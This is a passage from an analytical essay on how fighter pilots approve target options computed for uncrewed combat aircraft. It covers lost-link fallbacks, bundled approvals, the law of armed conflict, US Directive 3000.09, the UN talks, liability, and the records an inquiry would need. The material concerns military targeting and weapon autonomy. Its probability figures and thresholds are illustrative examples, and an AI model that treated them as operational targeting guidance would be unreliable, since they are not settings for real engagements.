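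A handover may not transfer all four powers over the aircraft. The new controller might be able to send B to a place but not to release its weapon. The limits may also change if B passes to another service or an ally, because allies often have stricter national rules. Suppose the first pilot works under a 75% limit and has approved an attack on Y, at 80%, and the new controller works under a 95% limit. If that approval remains valid after the handover, B will carry out an attack that its new controller could not have ordered. Approvals should therefore lapse at handover unless the new controller renews them, and B should follow the stricter limits until then.

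In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a serving US air battle manager, wants planners to define the conditions for transferring control in advance. The advice concerns headquarters and command aircraft, but it suits B just as well. Air Force doctrine already allows temporary or conditional authority, so an order could give a Navy pilot control of B for 20 minutes, or only if the first pilot's aircraft turns for home.

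### The link fails after approval

The pilot has approved "A to Y, B to X", assuming for this case that both contacts are hostile. B has received the order, and then its link fails before it acts. B can follow one of three fallbacks:

- Abort: B cancels the task and flies to an agreed place.
- Hold: B keeps clear, goes on tracking X, and waits for the link to return.
- Continue within limits: B carries out the task if it can do so before a set time and inside a set area, and otherwise aborts.

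The fallback also affects A, because the pilot still controls A and has to decide what to do with it. The table uses the earlier numbers to show the value left, and lower is better.

| The pilot's choice for A | B aborts or holds | B continues to X |
|---|---|---|
| Leave A on Y | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| Move A to X | 8.0 | 6.8 |

A pilot who knows what B will do should move A to X if B will abort and keep A on Y if B will continue. A pilot who doesn't know should move A unless B is at least 79% likely to continue. Much of the harm from a lost link therefore comes from not knowing what B will do, and any fixed rule for B that the pilot remembers reduces that harm.

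One reason for B to continue the attack after losing its link is that an opponent could otherwise cancel attacks by jamming. Penney wants CCAs to keep working on their missions even if, in the worst case, they lose communications. But if B continues, the pilot cannot call off the attack while the link is jammed, even after discovering that the target is friendly.

A time limit reduces that danger. Suppose that, for a doubtful contact like Y, news that would make the pilot call off the attack arrives at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that B is acting on an approval the pilot would have withdrawn is then about 5% after 30 seconds, 18% after two minutes and 39% after five. For a clear contact like X, where such news might arrive once in 100 minutes, the chance is only about 5% after five minutes. An area limit similarly keeps B away from a border or an airliner route that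 nobody considered when the pilot approved the option.

The best fallback therefore depends on the target. B could continue toward X for a minute or two, but it should hold if its task is to engage Y. In either case, it should stop if its own sensors make the identification less certain. Each option on the menu could show its fallback, so that the pilot approves both together.

The Air Force's public position doesn't settle this case. The release on the July firing says that a human operator maintains command and control of a CCA "at all times", which is literally impossible while the link is down. Either B must not fire without a working link, or an approval given before the failure counts as control, and the release doesn't specify which.

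### Central, distributed and delegated control

For more than 45 years, US Air Force doctrine called for "centralized control, decentralized execution". In 2021 the service changed this to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". The Mitchell Institute (2023) considers the change radical because it separates the authority to command from the work of control. A commander stays in overall charge but can give subordinates in several places the authority to plan, coordinate and direct. The Air Force adds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

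| Arrangement | Who pairs A and B with X and Y | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | A distant headquarters | One set of priorities and few double claims | Late decisions, and none if the link fails |
| Distributed | A battle manager with authority over a sector | Work continues if headquarters is cut off | Neighbouring sectors may work against each other |
| Delegated to the pilot | The pilot, within limits | The choice is close to the latest evidence | Heavy workload and a narrow view |
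| Delegated to software | A and B, within limits | Pairing can continue without the pilot | Nobody checks each pairing |

The Air Force's doctrine illustrates the danger of central control with an incident near Bihać, Bosnia, in March 1994, when French troops under UN command came under artillery fire. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the UN official who had to approve an attack took several hours. By then the weather was bad, the crews had trouble finding the targets again, and NATO cancelled the mission. The official had delayed because he was seeking a political settlement. Central control allowed him to put that aim first, but the aircraft lost their chance to attack.

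Another of the doctrine's cases, from the 1991 Gulf War, may be a better model for teaming. The US air headquarters gave a wing in Turkey three broad tasks and a large area of northern Iraq. Within those limits, the wing planned its own attacks, at 50 to 60 sorties a day, but headquarters could still order particular missions and occasionally did.

It isn't clear that this doctrine would give control to a lone pilot. Under it, the lowest reasonable level for control is an organisation with adequate staff, expertise, resources and communications, and a pilot in a single-seat fighter has no staff. On a strict reading, the battle manager controls and the pilot only executes, even when directing four other aircraft. The doctrine was written in 2023, before any Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) had flown, so the Air Force may well revise it.

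Galey makes the strongest case for sharing the same information with everyone while letting the people closest to the fight make most of the decisions. His model is the Battle of Britain, in which radar stations and observers fed a common picture to all of Fighter Command, but local sector stations sent up the fighters and guided them. He warns that senior officers who can watch a fight almost live are tempted to intervene in it. He would keep decisions central only for a short list of exceptions, such as a high risk of escalation, very scarce aircraft or irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to add to the list would have to justify it.

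His argument depends on the shared picture being right. If a network spreads a wrong identity for Y, every local decision-maker will make the same mistake, so distributing authority won't protect against it. A fighter pilot in 1940 also had a check of his own, because he usually saw the aircraft before firing. Y, which is at 80% and may be an airliner, arguably belongs among Galey's exceptions, while X does not. An air force could therefore let the pilot decide about X and refer the decision about Y to a higher authority if there is time.

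In the Chinese teaming concepts that CNA describes, the crewed fighter is always in command and sends orders to uncrewed aircraft ahead of it. This keeps the person making the choices fairly close to the aircraft that carry them out, so orders need not depend on a distant headquarters. But if the fighter is lost, someone else has to take over its uncrewed aircraft in the middle of a fight.

The arrangement may also be temporary, since China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* describes an ambition to move from a force centred on people to one centred on uncrewed systems. Chinese analysts see more immediate obstacles. According to Asia Times' summary of an April 2025 report by John Chen and Emilie Stuart, they fear confusion over command in large operations and think that centralised command and limited training restrict autonomy. Centralised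 command would also limit a fighter crew's authority, because its superiors would keep the decisions.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* is more positive about China's progress and finds that combat units began helping to validate teaming methods as early as 2024. Part of the evidence is a claim by one maintainer connected with the brigade, and that claim gives little information about who held which powers.

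### Is a bundle one decision or many?

When the pilot accepts "A to Y, B to X", one press approves two engagements. The Air Force's news release on the July firing contains both sides of the resulting dispute. It reserves the decision to release a weapon for a human operator, but also quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, as saying that a CCA can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if setting the parameters counts as deciding to release the weapon, which is much easier to accept for one aircraft and one known target than for ten targets.

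People who see a bundle as one decision can point out that its parts may only make sense together. The full swap leaves 5.8, but if the pilot approves A's half and rejects B's, it leaves 11.8, which is worse than sending A to X alone. Separate approvals also take longer. If each approval takes six seconds and sending the order takes ten, two approvals and the order take 22 seconds, but the swap expires after 17. With a single approval, the total is 16 seconds. They can also point out that commanders have always approved plans with many parts.

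The argument for having the pilot decide on each target separately is that the evidence differs from target to target. The evidence against X may be excellent and the evidence against Y thin, and a single accept button lets the pilot approve Y because the evidence against X is strong. Larger bundles make this worse. If each of ten targets is 95% likely to be hostile and the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is not. To be 95% sure that all ten are hostile, the pilot would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

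That calculation is easy to misuse, because ten separate approvals at 95% would carry the same 40% risk of at least one mistake if the pilot accepted them all. Separate approval reduces the risk only if the pilot examines each target and catches some of the mistakes. A pilot who accepts ten targets in ten seconds has formally made ten decisions but may not have assessed any of the targets.

A workable compromise is to let the pilot approve a bundle once, but only if every target in it is named and passes the limits on its own evidence. The pilot should then be able to call off any engagement separately, and the software should recompute the rest whenever one drops out. The swap would qualify if the evidence against Y were strong, but 80% is too weak.

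An order to defend an area for ten minutes can't meet that standard, because the targets may not have appeared yet. The pilot who gives it has approved a rule for choosing targets without judging any particular one. The commander could cap how many engagements such an order covers, or let the aircraft intercept and track a new contact but require fresh approval before they fire.

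## What do law and policy require of the human decision?

An air force can choose who approves an attack, but the law of armed conflict places duties on everyone who plans or decides upon one. In the example, these duties apply to the pilot who accepts "A to Y, B to X" and to the commander who set the limits that allowed the software to offer it, but not to the software.

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The US has not joined, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists an attacker's main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm, and taking feasible precautions.

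### What can a computed option settle?

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, which include enemy fighters but normally not airliners. An 80% probability that Y is hostile doesn't settle whether it may lawfully be attacked, because the other 20% may be friendly or civilian. Shooting down a friendly fighter would be a terrible mistake, but the rule exists to protect civilians. If 18 of the 20 points are for "friendly" and two are for "airliner", the chance of attacking civilians is 2%, and if the split is reversed, it is 18%. The option on the display would look the same in both cases, so the software should show the civilian probability separately.

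The Protocol sets no percentage. In attacks that may affect people on the ground, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target. Britain stated when it ratified the Protocol that "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A pilot with five seconds therefore has to do less checking than one with five minutes. For air combat more generally, the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions".

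Teaming can raise this standard. If B can look more closely at Y within 30 seconds and at little risk, that check is practicable, although it might not have been for a pilot flying alone. In that case, a menu that lists only engagements leaves out a step the law may require.

Software can do much of the verification. In 2009 a group of legal experts convened by Harvard published a manual on air and missile warfare that lists ways to verify an aircraft, including radar and infrared signatures, coded replies, formation, speed, altitude and air traffic control information. Data fusion combines largely the same information.

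Proportionality is much harder to compute. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose Y is over a town, and the software estimates that falling wreckage would kill two people. The pilot's display gives Y a value of 6 and X a value of 10, but these values only rank the targets against each other. They don't set how many deaths would be excessive. Someone has to judge that, and the judgment changes if Y turns out to be a bomber heading for a city.

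One precaution fits a menu well. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. In the earlier example, once A has gone to X, sending B to either contact removes another 1.2 in value. If both contacts are hostile, with X over open sea and Y over a town, the law favours sending B to X, although the two options score the same. The swap, which engages both contacts, scores one point better than either, and whether that still counts as a "similar" advantage is a matter of judgment.

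Attackers must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The pilot therefore still has this duty after approving an attack, which is another reason to limit how long B may continue after its link fails.

### Does a weapon review cover a list of options?

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States don't have to publish these reviews, and few describe how they carry them out. The US reviews its weapons under its own policy, which predates the Protocol.

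Software that only recommends targets isn't clearly a weapon, but "means or method" is a broader term than "weapon". The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that reviews should include decision aids that shape how forces attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor reports and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

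In practice, whether the software gets a legal review may depend on where it runs. A review of a fighter should include software that is part of its weapon controls, but lawyers could more easily classify the same program as a planning tool if it runs on a battle manager's laptop. A September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment doesn't apply to target lists for fighters, but it shows how much such a classification can matter. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, US officials should finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, avoids extensive review.

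The stronger argument is for reviewing the software wherever it runs, because a wrong option can lead to the same attack whether the software is on a laptop or in a cockpit. The review would also have to cover the settings. If reviewers tested a program with a 95% threshold for calling a contact hostile, lowering the threshold to 75% changes the risk, even if the code stays the same.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

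The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It divides weapon systems according to who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that an operator can override.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets and bring them to the operator's attention.

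A system that offers a menu and waits for the pilot's approval is therefore semi-autonomous. This covers levels two to five on the scale of automation described earlier. At level six, where B attacks Y unless the pilot objects in time, the system is autonomous, even though the display may look almost the same. An order to engage whatever enters an area for the next ten minutes would probably also make the system autonomous, because the operator hasn't selected the targets.

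The directive requires both kinds of system to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". US diplomats have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a system. Under that interpretation, the commander may have exercised some of the judgment behind "B to Y" before take-off, when approving the threshold.

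Other requirements apply more directly to a pilot's display. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and the system must give them clear feedback on its status. It must also complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or stop or ask for further input. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that the people who authorise or operate these systems must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

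Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles are exempt, as are semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode. A menu that requires human approval would normally not need the senior review, but it would if the same aircraft had a switch from level five to level six.

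None of this bans a particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters so when the revised directive came out (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### What changed in 2026?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest available, although the Pentagon may have issued a new one without publishing it. Yearly review would be much more frequent than before. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that a rule requiring action every ten years prompted the 2023 revision.

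The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A level-six countdown could meet that definition, since the pilot can watch and intervene. If the new directive used this definition as its test of human judgment, prior approval of each target would no longer be necessary.

US targeting doctrine has moved in a similar direction. An April 2026 revision isn't publicly available, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes possible "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions in today's systems. The chapter also notes serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it doesn't authorise any particular system.

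In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites Directive 3000.09 for the claim that the military has never used autonomous capabilities without a person in the loop. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's 2023 text, which explicitly provides for systems that select and engage targets without further human input. The directive's definitions are a better guide than the official's claim to whether a pilot must approve each target.

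Engineers also have to apply the policy when they build these systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that manages training on the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. But software that produces target lists needs monitoring after deployment more than most software does, because its error rate depends on what is flying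 nearby.

Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports an early step, though a panel's approval doesn't make a rule law. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. For a target list, the most useful update would specify what an operator must see before a choice counts as selecting a target.

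### Britain and China

Britain regulates military AI as a whole, while the US directive covers only weapon systems. The Ministry of Defence's internal rulebook for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. British policy defines AI broadly enough to include software that proposes targets, so whether a target menu legally counts as a weapon matters little. A separate 2022 policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the equivalent one in the US directive.

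In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China seems to mean that a weapon must have all five, in which case the ban would cover almost no weapons an air force would want to buy.

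None of the three governments has published a ruling on the arrangements in the next table, so the entries are the most likely readings.

| Arrangement | US (2023 directive) | Britain | China (2022 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot approves an option | Semi-autonomous, normally with no senior review | Allowed if the pilot's involvement suits the context | Acceptable |
| Software attacks unless the pilot vetoes it | Autonomous, with senior review unless exempt | Depends on whether a veto is enough in that context | Outside the ban, because the pilot can stop it |
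| Aircraft pick targets within an area | Autonomous, with senior review unless exempt | Depends on the limits and supervision | Outside the ban if a person can stop them |

All three governments would probably allow the first arrangement, and none of their policies sets a minimum time for the pilot to decide.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

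About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations. The US, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also reports that Russian objections over procedure led to several meetings being cancelled earlier in the week.

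A month earlier, 163 states had voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could eventually write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did, but the countries that build the most advanced aircraft might not join it.

The talks don't clearly cover decision aids. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, but the usual description, given by A News, is a system that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. A list that waits for a pilot falls outside that description, while a countdown that ends in an attack unless someone stops it probably falls inside, though a government could argue that the chance to veto counts as intervention. If the experts adopt the usual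 description, an air force could stay outside the new rules by adding an accept button, even if the pilot had very little time to press it.

### Four views of human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. It accepts that decision aids can help people follow the law, but wants them to support human judgment instead of replacing it, and worries about the pressure to decide faster. For X, a pilot with good evidence on the display can exercise some judgment in a few seconds, but for Y, the pilot can't judge a single-sensor identification in the seven seconds left before the swap expires. The ICRC's view therefore implies leaving that option off the menu until B has taken a closer look. It gives less guidance on how much judgment is enough, and a rule that only required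 human approval wouldn't settle that either.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban systems that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Its members have also criticised decision aids, particularly Lavender, Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used the software to identify targets without independent checks. Choosing individuals to bomb differs greatly from choosing between aircraft, but the officer's account illustrates the campaigners' main fear, that a person will approve everything the software suggests. Experiments on automation bias show that this fear is reasonable, though not that it holds for every pilot or display.

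Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that existing law already applies to every weapon and that a ban could rule out useful systems that nobody yet understands well. They are right that attacking an airliner doesn't become lawful because software proposed it. But the legal duty to check depends on what was practicable, so a pilot with seven seconds has to check less than a pilot with a minute, even if the air force designed the system to leave only seven. Existing law can address this only if it also covers the people who designed the procedure. The duties of those who plan attacks provide a basis for that, but it would be difficult to prove that a display setting made a particular attack unlawful.

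Some researchers argue that faster and better-informed decisions would reduce wrongful harm. In one of the best-known arguments, the roboticist Ronald Arkin says that a machine doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can take risks to identify a target that a frightened person might simply shoot. This fits the pilot's example well, since B can approach Y for a closer look and losing B would kill nobody. However, the argument supports choosing the option that sends B closer, rather than attacking sooner.

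Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite past mistaken strikes as one reason to seek better decision aids. They also report that a US Army corps used such software to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Whether the software reduces harm depends on what the army does with the time and people it saves. If software halves the share of attacks that are wrongful but triples the number of attacks, the number of wrongful attacks rises by half. The DASH experiments measured planning speed and plan quality but didn't test whether faster planning would change how many attacks a force carries out.

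### Who could have known?

Suppose B shoots down Y, and Y was an airliner. The software had counted A's report twice and computed 94% instead of 80%. That was above the 90% threshold the commander had set, so the software marked Y as hostile. The pilot accepted the option after five seconds.

| Person | Could have known | Probably couldn't have known |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | That only five seconds had gone into the check, and whatever the display showed about the sources | That two messages came from one observation |
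| Commander | The threshold, the civilian traffic in the area, and how often pilots rejected options | The error in this particular track |
| Developer | That the fusion method could count a report twice, and how often it did so in tests | Where and when the air force would use the software |

Courts generally judge a military decision on the information available at the time. After the Second World War, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge over destroying property in northern Norway, because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that military necessity required it. It convicted him on other charges. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a pilot who reasonably believed the display would probably not be convicted. The commander might also avoid conviction, unless reports had already shown that the system was misidentifying airliners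 and the commander had done nothing.

The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. In 1996 the US agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Such compensation matters, but it doesn't show which part of the system failed.

The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The people who wrote and tested the software can also be responsible, but it is difficult to sue them in the US. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a military helicopter, a contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it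 knew about and the government didn't. The last condition gives a developer who has found double counting in tests a good reason to report it, but less reason to test for it, so the air force should require that test in the contract.

### The record an inquiry would need

Without a record of the menu, an inquiry could find out that B fired and that the pilot had approved it, but not what the pilot had been choosing between. The record should include:

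- every option shown, with its score, evidence and expiry time
- the options that the software computed but left out, and the rule that removed each one
- the options that the pilot rejected or changed
- when each list appeared and when the pilot responded
- the source of every report behind each track
- the software version, values and thresholds in use, and who had set them
- who controlled each aircraft, and whether its links were working

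The omitted options matter because the pilot may have approved the best option on the display without knowing that a closer look was possible. The response time matters because a response after one second is strong evidence that the pilot didn't read the list, though taking ten seconds is only weak evidence of having read it.

Recording all 2,401 combinations of four aircraft and six contacts, at 20 bytes each, every second for two hours would take about 346 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory card. The harder problem is that losing B would also mean losing its records. B should therefore send short summaries to the other aircraft when the link allows, and the pilot's aircraft should keep its own copy of everything it displays.

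Records from many missions can also show problems before an accident. Suppose later analysis finds that 5% of the options offered were wrong, but pilots rejected only 0.5% of all options. Even if every rejection was correct, the pilots caught only a tenth of the errors. A commander who has seen those figures can no longer reasonably treat the pilot's approval as an effective check.

Pilots already review missions in detail after landing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, is working with the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit on ARCADE, an AI assistant that helps pilots review missions flown with uncrewed aircraft. ARCADE takes in the mission plans and flight data, and pilots can then ask it why an aircraft behaved as it did. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, compares it to having the uncrewed aircraft's pilot in the debriefing room. He says people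 could find the same answers in the raw data, but a debriefing may involve dozens of questions. The laboratory has delivered a prototype for the unit to test and hopes the whole Air Force will eventually use it.

In the airliner case, a pilot might ask ARCADE why B's track showed 94%. A useful answer would point to the two messages and their common source, but the tool might instead give a plausible story about Y's speed and route. The project's leader, Andrew Heier, acknowledges that the tool, like public language models, has problems with hallucinations and bias. He says the team has made progress on them, but the laboratory's account gives no error rates. An inquiry could use such a tool to find the relevant entries quickly, but it should base its findings on the entries themselves.

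Debriefings can also conflict with legal inquiries. Pilots learn most when they can admit that they accepted an option without reading it, and they will be less willing to do so if a prosecutor may see the transcript. The US Air Force already handles this conflict after serious accidents by running a confidential safety investigation separately from the one whose report it can release. It could do the same for ARCADE. Both investigations would get the flight data and the record of the menu, but only the safety investigation would get what pilots say in the debriefing.
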